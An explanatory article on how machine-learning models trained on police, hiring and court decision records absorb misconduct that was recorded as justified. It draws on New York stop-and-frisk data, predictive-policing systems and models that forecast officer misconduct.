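# Learning from institutional decision records that contain rationalized misconduct

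## What decision records contain and how models learn from them

Institutions keep written records of their staff's decisions. A police officer who stops someone fills in a form, a hiring manager notes why one applicant got the job, and a doctor enters a treatment and the reasons for it in the patient's chart. These records are attractive for machine learning, in which a program adjusts its numerical settings (its parameters) until its output fits a set of examples. A model trained on past decisions can recommend the next one or draft the paperwork for it.

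Some of those past decisions were wrong, and often nothing in the file shows it. An officer with no lawful ground for a stop, for example, still has to write a ground on the form. Researchers call the person whose decisions a model learns from the demonstrator, and call a demonstrator suboptimal when those decisions fall short of the goal the model should serve. Clumsy demonstrators are a fairly mild problem because their errors can cancel out, as when a model learns from enough drivers, some of whom drift left and others right. Averaging does not remove misconduct that many officers share and that each of them explains in writing.

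### The parts of a record

A decision record is an institution's stored account of one decision. It contains the facts as someone wrote them down, the action taken, the stated reason, and any later official finding, such as "within policy" or "accident". The action is usually the most certain of these, because a stop, for example, either happened or did not. The same person tends to write both the facts and the stated reason, often after the event. A superior or an auditor makes the official finding but may have little evidence beyond what that person wrote, so a record that appears to contain several pieces of evidence can rest on one person's account.

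Some decisions leave no record. Denerstein (2026) wrote *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report* for a federal court as independent monitor of the New York City Police Department. The monitor's team checked 38 stops from the last quarter of 2025 and found that officers had filed no report for seven.

Rationalized misconduct is a decision that broke law, policy or professional standards, or was a plain error, but is recorded as justified. If a supervisor marks an unlawful stop as unlawful, the stop is still misconduct, but the supervisor has corrected the record. The problem arises when someone who had only the file would count the decision as a good one. The definition does not depend on what the decision-maker believed, which varies a good deal.

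### Pretext, rationalization and habit

In a deliberate pretext, the decision-maker knows the stated reason is false. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Baltimore City Police Department* (2016) describes a patrol officer who was ordered to stop a group of young Black men on a corner and objected that there was no valid reason to do so. According to PBS's *How Baltimore's Police Policy Led to Freddie Gray*, the sergeant answered, "Then make something up."

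Institutional habit can supply the reason before the encounter takes place. Baltimore Brew's *Officer Doe Observed a Black Male* (2016) reprints a passage from the same investigation in which a shift commander emailed officers a template for describing trespassing arrests. Anchorage Daily News' *Justice Department releases blistering report of racial bias by Baltimore police* (2016) noted that the template already described the person arrested as "A BLACK MALE". Officers could paste in the text without inventing anything or even thinking about it.

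A sincere after-the-fact rationalization is harder to catch, because the decision-maker believes it. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to assign male and female applicants to gender-stereotypical jobs. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than rating men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

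It is uncertain how many people do this. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024) had 240 participants act as employers, choosing between pairs of candidates for a logic task and earning money for picking the better performer. Between equally qualified candidates, they chose the man 57% of the time, although the women had not performed worse. Some employers favoured women when the two candidates had identical qualifications, where bias would have been obvious, but favoured men when the candidates held different certificates. Barron and colleagues estimate that 4–8% of all the employers discriminated against women only when a difference in certificates could hide it. The experiment could not determine whether these employers were fooling themselves or managing how they looked to others. In a file, each of those choices would have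 a respectable reason, such as the man having the more relevant certificate, and the pattern would be visible only by comparing several choices by the same person.

A learning algorithm treats a stated reason the same way whether the writer lied, believed it or copied it out of habit, because the words on the form are the same. The difference matters to anyone trying to repair the data. A person who lied knows the truth and might admit it under questioning, but a sincere rationalizer will give the same answer again. Habit tends to leave a statistical trace, because the same phrase appears in cases that have little in common.

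### Copying decisions and inferring goals

Imitation learning trains a model to choose what the demonstrator would choose. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised prediction. Let *n* be the number of recorded decisions, *xᵢ* everything the model sees about case *i*, and *aᵢ* the action on record. The model has parameters *θ*, and π_θ(*a* | *x*) is the probability it gives to action *a* when it sees *x*. Training looks for the *θ* that makes this sum as large as possible:

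L(θ) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ln π_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Each term is zero if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose there are *m* cases that the model cannot distinguish, and officers made a stop in *k* of them. A model that predicts a stop with probability *p* scores *k* ln *p* + (*m* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*) on those cases, which is highest at *p* = *k*/*m*. A clone therefore reproduces the demonstrators' rate among cases it cannot distinguish.

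No term in the sum measures whether a stop was lawful. Training instead relies on the assumption, stated in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), that the expert acts optimally. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) classes a cloned policy as descriptive, a model of behaviour as it is, and reserves "normative" for models of the best behaviour. An institution that lets a cloned policy recommend decisions is therefore using a description of behaviour as advice. The policy may also imitate poorly in use, because each action changes the situations that come next. For that reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use.

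Reinforcement learning, which trains on a numerical reward, has the same problem if the reward comes from the record. For *LegalOne* (2026), a family of legal language models, developers gave a reward of 1 when the predicted prison term or fine fell within 10% of the recorded one, and 0 otherwise. This rule rewards a prediction for being close to the recorded sentence, whether or not that sentence was just.

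Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) asks what the demonstrator was after. It infers a reward, meaning a set of goals and their weights, that would make the recorded actions sensible. Since people make mistakes, most versions assume a demonstrator who is only noisily rational. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the usual formula:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

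Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the chosen action, and *a′* ranges over all available actions. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the reward expected later if the demonstrator continues to act well. The parameter *β* ≥ 0 measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and as *β* approaches infinity the demonstrator always picks the best action. For one-off decisions, the reward replaces *Q*, as in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). The learner searches for rewards that would have made the recorded actions likely.

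When the rewards of two actions differ by 1 and *β* = 1, the demonstrator picks the better action about 73% of the time. Raising either *β* or the reward difference to 3, while the other stays at 1, increases this to about 95%, because behaviour depends only on their product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for this whole class of models. An analyst therefore can't tell from the actions whether officers cared a little and chose carefully or cared a lot and chose carelessly. The analyst has to assume a *β*, and the assumption affects the inferred rewards. In the experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used small simulated grid worlds, learning from scarce data worked best when the learner assumed the expert was less rational than it really was.

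Jarrett and colleagues point to a more general limit, an impossibility result showing that an analyst can't learn anything useful about people's goals from their behaviour alone, without assuming something about the goals or how the people plan. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but it suits misconduct poorly because it allows only for random slips, which are rarer the more they set back the person's goals. Systematic errors, which many demonstrators repeat in the same kind of case, don't look random, so an analyst using this assumption would interpret them as something the demonstrators wanted.

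### Three routes for a justification into a model

Cloning and IRL can both work without the stated reason for a decision. A justification affects training only where developers include it, and they can include it in three places.

The written reason can be an input, one of the facts in *xᵢ* from which the model predicts the action. The nearest published parallel is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a model trained to imitate a driver from views of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. It fits the recordings well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking and can't be used to decide when to start. A reason written after someone is stopped is likewise an effect of the action the model has to predict. The paper also reprints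 simulator results by Wang and colleagues, in which a model given the car's own past path predicted held-out driving better than a model without it, yet covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a model was trained on factual questions that came with an irrelevant pair of answer tags and usually required a web search. When the experimenters attached the tags to a mathematics question, the model searched the web, though the task called for running code.

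A model can also learn to write justifications. *ALARB* (2025), which presents a collection of Arabic court cases, fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on chosen examples) to produce a court's reasoning and predict its verdict, and the model's predictions improved markedly. But a court's written reasoning may not be what led to its verdict. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal, varying a precedent and some legally irrelevant details about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

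Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that there were only 31 judges, and that a defendant's remorse might bear on criminal intent. They gave GPT-4o the same appeal, and it followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, much as 91 law students had done in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024). Posner and Saran decided against fine-tuning the model to resemble the judges. They argued that published opinions would be unlikely to teach it a factor that the opinions leave out, and that any shift towards the judges' results would more plausibly come from statistical links between the facts of a case and the verdict. They did not test this prediction. If it is right, a model trained on both facts and verdicts could pick up the judges' bias while learning to write opinions that show no trace of it.

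Last, a justification can act as a quality label, because developers who know that a dataset contains bad decisions may keep only those that the institution approved. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that New York police supervisors approved 99% of stops in the first half of 2025, while the monitor's team judged 11% of the same stops unlawful. If a developer dropped the 1% that supervisors rejected, about 10% of the remaining stops would still be unlawful, even if every rejected stop was unlawful. The gap for stops had narrowed a little by the last quarter of 2025, when supervisors found 2% unlawful and the monitor found 9%. But the gap was wider for searches, of which supervisors found 8% unlawful and the monitor found 25%.

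The department's own audit unit judged 6% of stops and 15% of searches unlawful, which is closer to the monitor's findings. The department therefore already produces a better label. But of 305 stops that the unit judged unlawful in the first half of 2025, local commands took no action on 97 and rejected the unit's finding on 29.

### An invented set of stops

A small invented example lets us follow each route with exact numbers because, unlike in a real file, we know the truth about every case. Officers meet 1,000 people and stop all 200 who give real grounds for a stop. Of the 800 who give none, 400 are in district A, where officers stop 280, and 400 are in district B, where they stop 20. On every form the officer writes "furtive movement", which was a checkbox on New York's real stop forms. Supervisors later find every stop justified.

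| Group | People | Stops | Forms with "furtive movement" | Stops found justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grounds | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No grounds, district A | 400 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| No grounds, district B | 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Three in five of the stops are groundless, and neither the stated reason nor the official finding separates them from the rest.

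The first clone receives the "furtive movement" box as an input, with a blank for everyone the officers let go. The box matches the action in all 1,000 cases, so the clone predicts every stop perfectly and its training sum reaches zero, the highest possible value, but it learns nothing about real grounds. If the clone has to advise before the officer has written anything, the box is blank and the clone recommends stopping nobody, not even the 200 people who gave real grounds. If the officer ticks the box before asking, the clone approves every stop.

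Another clone is trained without the box. Its two inputs are whether the person gave real grounds and which district the encounter is in. By the *k*/*m* rule, it stops everyone who gave real grounds, and it stops 70% of people who gave none in district A and 5% in district B. Its training sum is about −324, far worse than the zero of the clone with the box, so a developer who compared the two on fit to the records would pick the clone with the box. The clone without the box has at least learned that real grounds lead to a stop, but it has also learned that a person who gave none is fourteen times as likely to be stopped in A as in B. Over another 1,000 encounters like those in the records, it would make about 300 groundless stops, as the officers did.

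*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a similar shift in a drone flight controller trained by imitation. The controller had been copying its own last velocity command, and when the developers withheld that command, it relied on the measured velocity instead. Likewise, a model denied the box can still use the district, and if the district were withheld too, it could use whatever else differs between the two places. The model needs an input showing whether there were real grounds for a stop, which forms that all carry the same two words cannot provide. Someone would have to supply it from elsewhere, for instance by watching body-camera footage of the encounters, including those that ended without a stop.

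## New York's stop-and-frisk forms, 2003 to 2013

The "furtive movements" box comes from the UF-250, a form that New York police officers had to complete after stopping someone on suspicion of a crime. Officers filled in millions of these forms at the height of the city's stop-and-frisk programme. The department publishes the data every year, so researchers can compare the reasons officers gave with local crime rates and with what officers found on the people they stopped.

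### The form and the law behind it

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court let police officers briefly stop a person on less evidence than an arrest requires. The officer needs more than a hunch and must be able to state specific facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a crime, a standard called reasonable suspicion. To frisk the person (pat down their outer clothing), the officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous.

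Until 2003, New York officers described their reasons for a stop in their own words. Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, explain that the settlement of an earlier lawsuit, *Daniels v. City of New York*, replaced these descriptions with tick-boxes. The form had eighteen specific boxes, such as "fits description" and "suspicious bulge", and two marked "other". The plaintiffs and the city together drew the main reasons from court decisions, so that officers would be choosing from reasons that could survive a constitutional challenge.

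The form also recorded the time and place, a description of the person, the suspected crime, and whether the officer frisked or arrested the person or found a weapon. Officers filled in the whole form after the stop, when they already knew the outcome.

Officers made more than 685,000 stops in 2011, about seven times as many as in 2002. Nearly nine in ten stops ended with neither an arrest nor a summons. Between 2004 and mid-2013, about 52% of the people officers stopped were Black and 31% were Hispanic. Less than a quarter of the city's residents were Black and about 28% were Hispanic.

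In August 2013 a federal judge ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's stops violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also concluded that the most plausible explanation for the rise in stops was pressure on officers to make more of them, as *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (Grunwald and Fagan, 2019) recounts. A monitor now checks the department's stops under the orders that followed the ruling.

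The programme looked much better than that on the forms. *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) describes an analysis in the case that sorted stops by which boxes the officer had ticked. "Furtive movements" alone did not count as reasonable suspicion, but "furtive movements" with "high crime area" did. By this test, only about 5% of stops lacked a sufficient reason, though the judge thought the true share was probably considerably higher. The analysis assumed that every tick was true, so an officer could make a groundless stop pass by ticking one more box.

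### How the reasons became scripts

Fagan and Geller examined about 4.6 million stops from 2004 to 2012 to see whether officers' reasons described individual people or followed a formula. They combined the forms' overlapping boxes into nine groups and tracked how often officers used each group every quarter. The average number of reasons per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8. Officers gave an evasive or furtive movement as a reason in about 40% of stops in 2004 and over 60% in 2011. They used "other", which required them to write something specific, less and less. These two trends suggest that more careful record-keeping does not explain the rise in reasons per stop, although Fagan and Geller acknowledge that it could.

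The "high crime area" box is easier to test because it can be checked against crime statistics. Fagan and Geller ranked precincts by crime rate and found that officers in the safest fifth ticked the box about as often as officers in the most dangerous fifth.

In a separate test, Fagan and Geller used statistical models to predict each precinct's quarterly number of stops from its population, racial make-up, wealth, crime and number of officers. They then added the reasons officers gave for the stops. If those reasons reflected what officers were responding to, the predictions should have improved a good deal. In five of the seven models, the share of variation explained rose by 10 percentage points or less. It nearly doubled for drug stops, but mainly because officers had ticked "drug transaction", which does little more than repeat the suspected crime. This is weaker evidence than the crime-rate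 comparison, because a reason can be true of the person stopped without helping to predict a precinct's total.

Fagan and Geller conclude that these scripts varied with the suspect's race and the neighbourhood, but their graphs and tables break the reasons down by date, local crime and suspected offence, not by race. The direct evidence on race comes from Grunwald and Fagan's study of 2,455,030 stops from 2007 to 2012. They left out stops that followed a radio call and matched the rest to reported crime in areas as small as a few city blocks.

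Officers ticked "high crime area" in 57% of these stops, and in 98% of the small areas they ticked it at least 30% of the time. Crime rates explained about 1% of the variation in whether an officer ticked the box, even in Grunwald and Fagan's best model. This measure is rarely high for a yes-or-no choice, so comparisons with other predictors are more informative. Moving from an area with almost no Black residents to one where all residents were Black raised the chance of a tick more than moving from the safest area in the city to the most dangerous. The same officer in the same area was also more likely to tick the box for a young Black man. Even after allowing for where officers worked, about 40% of them ticked the box in more than three-quarters of their stops, while roughly a quarter ticked it in only about 25%.

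Fagan was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Floyd*, so it matters that other researchers found serious problems in the same public data by a different method.

### Estimating the chance of a weapon

Goel and colleagues wanted to know how likely each person was to have a weapon at the moment the officer decided to make the stop. They used the 760,502 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the suspected crime was criminal possession of a weapon. For these stops the form shows whether the stated suspicion was correct. An arrest would have been a worse measure because it depends more on the officer's discretion and may be for something unrelated, such as drugs.

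They began by collecting what an officer could have known beforehand: the person's appearance, the time and place, how long the officer had watched, whether there had been a radio call, and the ticked reasons. To this they added the local hit rate, which is the share of nearby weapon stops in the previous year that produced a weapon, with closer stops counting for more:

h(s) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/2) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/2)

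Here *s* is the location of the new stop, *dᵢ* is its distance in kilometres from earlier stop *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if officers found a weapon during that earlier stop and 0 if not. A stop 1 km away has a weight of about 0.61, and one 3 km away has a weight of about 0.01.

A logistic regression then turned these facts into a probability:

P(weapon) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = Σₖ αₖxₖ + Σₖ≤ₗ βₖₗxₖxₗ

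Each *x* is one fact about the stop, and *α* and *β* are weights the computer fits to the data. The products *xₖxₗ* let the effect of one fact depend on another, so a suspicious object can count differently in public housing than on the street. With all pairs included, the model had 7,705 variables.

Goel and colleagues fitted the weights to 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested them on 288,158 stops from the next two years. If we pick one test stop that produced a weapon and one that did not, the model gives the first a higher probability 83% of the time. The predicted probabilities also roughly matched how often officers found weapons. For example, officers found weapons in about 5% of the stops where the model predicted a 5% chance.

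Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in 3% of the test stops. The estimated chance of finding one was below 1% in 43% of the stops, and below 0.5% in 19%. Courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, so these figures do not prove that any particular stop was unlawful. But in every stop, the officer had recorded a suspicion that the person was carrying a weapon.

The chance of finding a weapon was below 1% for 49% of the Black people stopped on this suspicion, 34% of the Hispanic people and 19% of the white people. Much of the gap came from location, because officers stopped people on less evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing. To examine the rest of the gap, Goel and colleagues used the model to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each stop of a Black person if that person had been white and everything else had been the same. The average rose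 from 2.5% to 3.8%, which suggests that officers also required less evidence to stop Black people. The data can't show whether this came from prejudice or from mistaken beliefs about who carries weapons.

One objection is that officers notice things the form leaves out, so some of these stops had better grounds than the model could detect. Goel and colleagues reply that the department designed the form to capture what mattered, and that officers had a legal incentive to record it. Another objection is that the police may have wanted to deter people from carrying weapons, regardless of what any single stop produced. Even if so, officers did not record deterrence as their reason on the forms, and the Fourth Amendment generally prohibits random searches even if they deter crime.

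### How much the boxes reveal

Some of the reasons did help predict whether a stop would turn up a weapon. Goel and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with only the eighteen specific reasons, the precinct and the type of place. They did not allow a reason to lower the predicted chance of a weapon, and thirteen of the eighteen had zero weight. The table shows some of the weights alongside Fagan and Geller's figures for how often officers ticked each box. The two columns cover different sets of stops, since Fagan and Geller counted stops for every suspected crime.

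| Box | Share of all stops, 2004–2012 | Weight in the weapon model |
|---|---|---|
| High crime area | 56.0% | 0 |
| Time of day | 36.9% | 0 |
| Casing | 28.8% | 0 |
| Changed direction | 24.0% | 0 |
| Ongoing investigation | 12.8% | 0.1 |
| Report of witness or victim | 12.4% | 0.1 |
| Suspicious bulge | 8.9% | 0.6 |
| Suspicious object | 2.7% | 2.6 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 2.3% | 0.8 |

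A weight of 2.6 multiplies the odds of a weapon by about 13. Where the chance would otherwise be 1%, ticking "suspicious object" raises it to about 12%, and ticking "suspicious bulge" raises it to about 1.8%. "Furtive movements" also had a weight of zero. Officers ticked that box so freely that it no longer separated people who had a weapon from those who did not, though a furtive movement may still sometimes indicate one.

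Grunwald and Fagan found that, among stops with the same other reasons, officers were less likely to find a weapon or make an arrest when they had ticked the "high crime area" box. They suggest that officers may have added the box to their weakest stops. Officers may also have stopped people on less evidence in dangerous areas, but use of the box was too loosely related to actual crime for this to explain much.

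The high weight on "suspicious object" also calls for caution, because officers ticked the boxes after the frisk, and an officer who had just found a knife had good reason to remember a suspicious object. Goel and colleagues treat the reasons as known before the stop, as the law requires, but the forms don't show whether they were. Some of the thirteenfold increase may therefore reflect hindsight, as when the brake light helped a model to "predict" braking. Still, the box covered objects in plain view, and most of the weapons were knives, so officers had probably seen the weapon in many of these cases.

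### The order of March 2013

On 5 March 2013, shortly before the *Floyd* trial, the department's chief of patrol ordered officers to give their supervisors a written account of the reasons for every stop at the end of each shift. Officers were already supposed to write such notes in their own notebooks, but supervisors would now receive them. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo used the sudden change as a natural experiment, comparing about 830,000 weapon stops before and after that date.

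The hit rate had been steady at around 3.5% for years. On the day of the order it rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Weapon stops fell by as many as 120 a day, with no detectable change in the number of weapons found. Fewer stops alone would not have raised the hit rate, because stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 without raising it. One of the six officers Mummolo interviewed remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now," and several described a fear of scrutiny.

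If the forms are accurate, officers abruptly stopped making weak stops but kept making strong ones, without new training. They must have been able to tell the difference before the order, at least roughly, and many of the earlier stops were not honest mistakes about who looked dangerous. Goel and colleagues report that officers made 88% fewer weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 than in the same months of 2012, and that the 2013 stops had a hit rate of 11%. They estimate that the same number of stops, chosen by their model, would have had a hit rate of 17%.

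Another possible explanation is that officers kept making fruitless stops but no longer filed the forms. Mummolo considers such reporting bias very unlikely. He shows that officers did not simply relabel failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes, because stops for other crimes also fell and their weapon hit rate hardly changed. But missing forms would also lower the count in every category and leave the number of weapons unchanged, so they are hard to rule out from the forms alone.

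Evidence from elsewhere makes a real change in behaviour more plausible. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, collected data on stops in 16 US cities between 2019 and 2023. As frisks fell, the share that turned up a gun rose in almost every city but never exceeded 10%. The share that turned up any contraband, mostly drugs, hardly changed. They do not claim that the fall in frisks caused the rise in the share that found guns, but we would expect such a rise if officers give up their least promising frisks first.

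### Bulges in 2025

Written accounts can become as formulaic as tick-boxes did. In *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor*, Denerstein (2026) examined three specialized units whose officers patrol in unmarked cars and look for crime on their own initiative. In November 2025, two officers on the same team filed reports four days apart, each describing a rectangular bulge that resembled "the outline of a firearm". Neither frisk found anything, and the same supervisor reviewed both reports. Two officers on another team filed reports eighteen minutes apart, each describing an object "at least 3 inches long and dense". One of those frisks found no weapon and the other found a toy pistol, so a stock phrase is not always false.

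"Suspicious bulge" was one of the few checkboxes that predicted a weapon in Goel and colleagues' data. A model trained on those forms could now give the phrase too much weight, because officers have since learned to write it.

The monitor's team judged 83% of these units' stops lawful in 2025, compared with 94% for other officers. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Denerstein accepts the officer's written account unless the body-camera video clearly contradicts it. The judgments are still informative, since 23% of the stops judged lawful led to an arrest, compared with 10% of those judged unlawful. Among weapon stops that officers began on their own initiative, 8.7% of the lawful stops and 3.6% of the unlawful ones led to a weapon arrest. That difference could easily be chance, since only two of the 56 unlawful stops led to such an arrest.

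Officers still don't file a form for many stops. The NYPD Monitor estimates on its website that they failed to report over 5,500 stops properly in 2025, or 18% of the total. The share was 40% in 2022. If officers are more likely to skip the form when they find nothing, the recorded hit rates are too high.

### Predicting stops and predicting weapons

A model trained to predict stops from the UF-250 data alone would learn nothing useful, because every form records a stop. The developer would also need examples of people whom officers saw but did not stop, which the forms don't include.

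A practical substitute is to predict the number of stops in each place and period, as Fagan and Geller did. Such a model would learn how heavily officers policed each precinct, including the effects of the pressure for numbers and the lower standard in public housing. It would be little use as advice elsewhere, since Abrams and Goonetilleke found that stop rates differed between cities by a factor of almost 100 and did not follow crime. It would also go out of date quickly. A model fitted to forms from before 5 March 2013 would have predicted too many weapon stops on that day.

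The developer could instead train a model to predict what officers did next, such as a frisk, which followed 56% of stops. The reasons officers ticked on the form would probably improve its predictions, but partly because officers chose them to justify frisks they had already made. A model trained to fill in the boxes would learn to tick "high crime area" in more than half of stops, almost regardless of how much crime the area had.

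A model trained to predict weapons uses the same forms, but it predicts whether the officer found one. In the *Floyd* analysis, ticking "furtive movements" and "high crime area" together counted as reasonable suspicion. The simpler weapon model gives that combination no weight and uses the usual rate for the precinct and type of place. Goel and colleagues ranked the test stops with their full model and found that officers could have recovered half the weapons with 6% of the stops, and 90% of them with 58%. Black people made up 44% of those stopped in the highest-ranked tenth of stops, compared with 61% in all weapon stops.

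These estimates apply only to people whom officers would have stopped anyway, since nobody knows what people who were not stopped were carrying. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed the model as a second check, after an officer has decided to make a stop. Finding a weapon also does not show that the officer had lawful grounds. Fagan and Geller cite a 2007 New York decision which held that seeing what looks like a knife clipped inside a pocket is not enough for a stop, because the knife may be legal. Yet the simpler weapon model gives more weight to "suspicious object" than to any other reason for a stop.

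## Police databases in crime forecasting and report-writing software

Police departments also feed their records into software that forecasts crime, a practice known as predictive policing. Some products estimate where crimes are likely to happen, and others estimate who is likely to commit one or be a victim. Developers build both kinds mainly from past police data, such as reported crimes, arrests and calls for help. An unlawful arrest looks like any other in that data, so it can raise the predicted risk for a person or a street.

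### Forecasts from tainted records

Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, looked for places where forecasting software could have drawn on data from periods of police misconduct. They needed evidence of misconduct from outside the police files, so they chose 13 US jurisdictions where government investigations or court-supervised agreements had documented corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. In each, the police had developed or used forecasting software during the same period. In nine, data from the period of misconduct was available to the software. The public evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

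Data scientists usually use "dirty data" to mean missing, wrong or inconsistently formatted entries. Richardson and colleagues widened the term to include data produced or influenced by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices, such as records of arrests based on planted evidence and crime figures manipulated by commanders. An arrest record can therefore be dirty even if the name, time and place are correct, and ordinary data cleaning would not detect the problem.

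Their strongest case is Chicago. Federal investigators found that officers there had written false or inaccurate reports of unconstitutional conduct that video or other evidence revealed. During the same years the department used its Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. At least four of the list's eight inputs came from arrest records, whether or not the arrests led to convictions. Data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under 30 had a score.

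Unlawful arrests could therefore affect the scores, but Richardson and colleagues did not measure by how much, which would have required recalculating the scores without the suspect arrests. They also cite an analysis which found that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime. Almost 70% of this group had a high score, which could not have resulted from an unlawful arrest of the person scored.

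The evidence for New Orleans is less direct. In 2012, a year after federal investigators reported unlawful stops, searches and arrests there, the city accepted free analysis software from the data company Palantir. Officials' slides listed police reports and officers' notes on street encounters among the software's sources, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had corrected these records. The software identified the people involved in violence as overwhelmingly young Black men, a group the police had disproportionately targeted. Richardson and colleagues accept that this overlap may have other explanations.

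A federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had made unconstitutional traffic stops of Latino drivers. Richardson and colleagues found no forecasting software at the office, but four cities in the county had used or tested some. Two of those cities had access to the sheriff's data through a regional platform, but no public document confirmed that the data went into a forecast. Throughout the study, the researchers could show that tainted records were available, but secrecy prevented them from tracing a particular unlawful arrest to a particular prediction.

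Some companies tried to avoid the problem by choosing their data more carefully. PredPol, which sold forecasts of where crime would happen, said it used only the type, place and time of each crime. It left out drug offences and traffic citations because they depend heavily on officers' discretion. This removes some of the worst data, but the remaining fields can also be wrong. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error became known only after the department had begun working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence showing whether those records entered the system.

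In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) got around the secrecy by taking an algorithm that PredPol's developers had published and simulating its use on Oakland's police records of drug offences. They compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mostly to poorer neighbourhoods with many Black and Latino residents, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. PredPol's product excluded drug offences, so the simulation shows what this kind of algorithm does with skewed records rather than what the company's customers received.

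The skew can also grow. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug use, but police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. The software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and officers record only what they find there. After they record another 100 offences, the totals are 160 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%. The file now reflects where people use drugs less accurately than before, even though every new entry is accurate.

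Most of these systems are no longer in use. New Orleans cancelled its Palantir contract in 2018 after a public backlash over its secrecy, Chicago stopped using its list in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. The police records remain, however. Richardson and colleagues point out that court-ordered reforms change what officers do from then on, with little or no attention to the data that earlier misconduct produced.

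### Predicting which officers will commit misconduct

Police records can also help predict officers' own misconduct. After the federal investigation, a court-approved agreement required Chicago to build a system to identify high-risk officers early enough to help them. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, tested models for this purpose using the department's data. They belong to or work with a University of Chicago research centre that helped the department build the system, so they were not independent evaluators.

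The data contained 113,768 observations from 2010 to 2018, each describing one officer in one year. The model used counts of each officer's past complaints, uses of force, arrests and absences, along with the officer's assignment and experience, to estimate the chance of misconduct over the next two years. Stoddard and colleagues tested it only on officers whose records were not in the training data.

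They counted on-duty misconduct only when investigators had sustained a complaint, that is, found that the event happened and broke policy. For off-duty misconduct, such as domestic violence, they counted every complaint.

| Result | On duty | Off duty |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with misconduct within two years | 1.9% | 5% |
| Chance that the model ranks an officer with later misconduct above one without | 75% | 68% |
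| Misconduct rate among the 1% of officers with the highest predicted risk | 12.3% | 29.9% |
| Share of officers with misconduct who were in the top 5% by predicted risk | 22% | 19% |

The model does much better than chance, but it would be a poor basis for punishment. Flagging the top 5% would select about 630 officers a year. By the table's figures, only about 50 of them would later have a sustained on-duty complaint, and nearly 190 officers outside the group would also have one. Stoddard and colleagues propose using the predictions to decide who gets extra training or support, where a mistaken flag does less harm.

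Stoddard and colleagues tested a common objection to such systems, that they may penalize hard work because busy officers attract more complaints. An officer's assignment and activity, such as arrests and guns recovered, explained 41% of the variation in on-duty risk scores. When the researchers removed this part of the scores, the adjusted model still flagged 70% of the officers the original had flagged. Where the two versions disagreed, the original was more accurate.

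A more serious problem is that the model learns from official findings. If well-connected officers tend to escape sustained complaints, the model may learn to predict who has connections. Stoddard and colleagues tested this using a change in Chicago, where investigators began sustaining a much larger share of on-duty complaints in 2017, while total complaints, reports of force and police shootings fell. The most likely explanation is better investigation, since the city had introduced body cameras and overhauled the agency that handled complaints.

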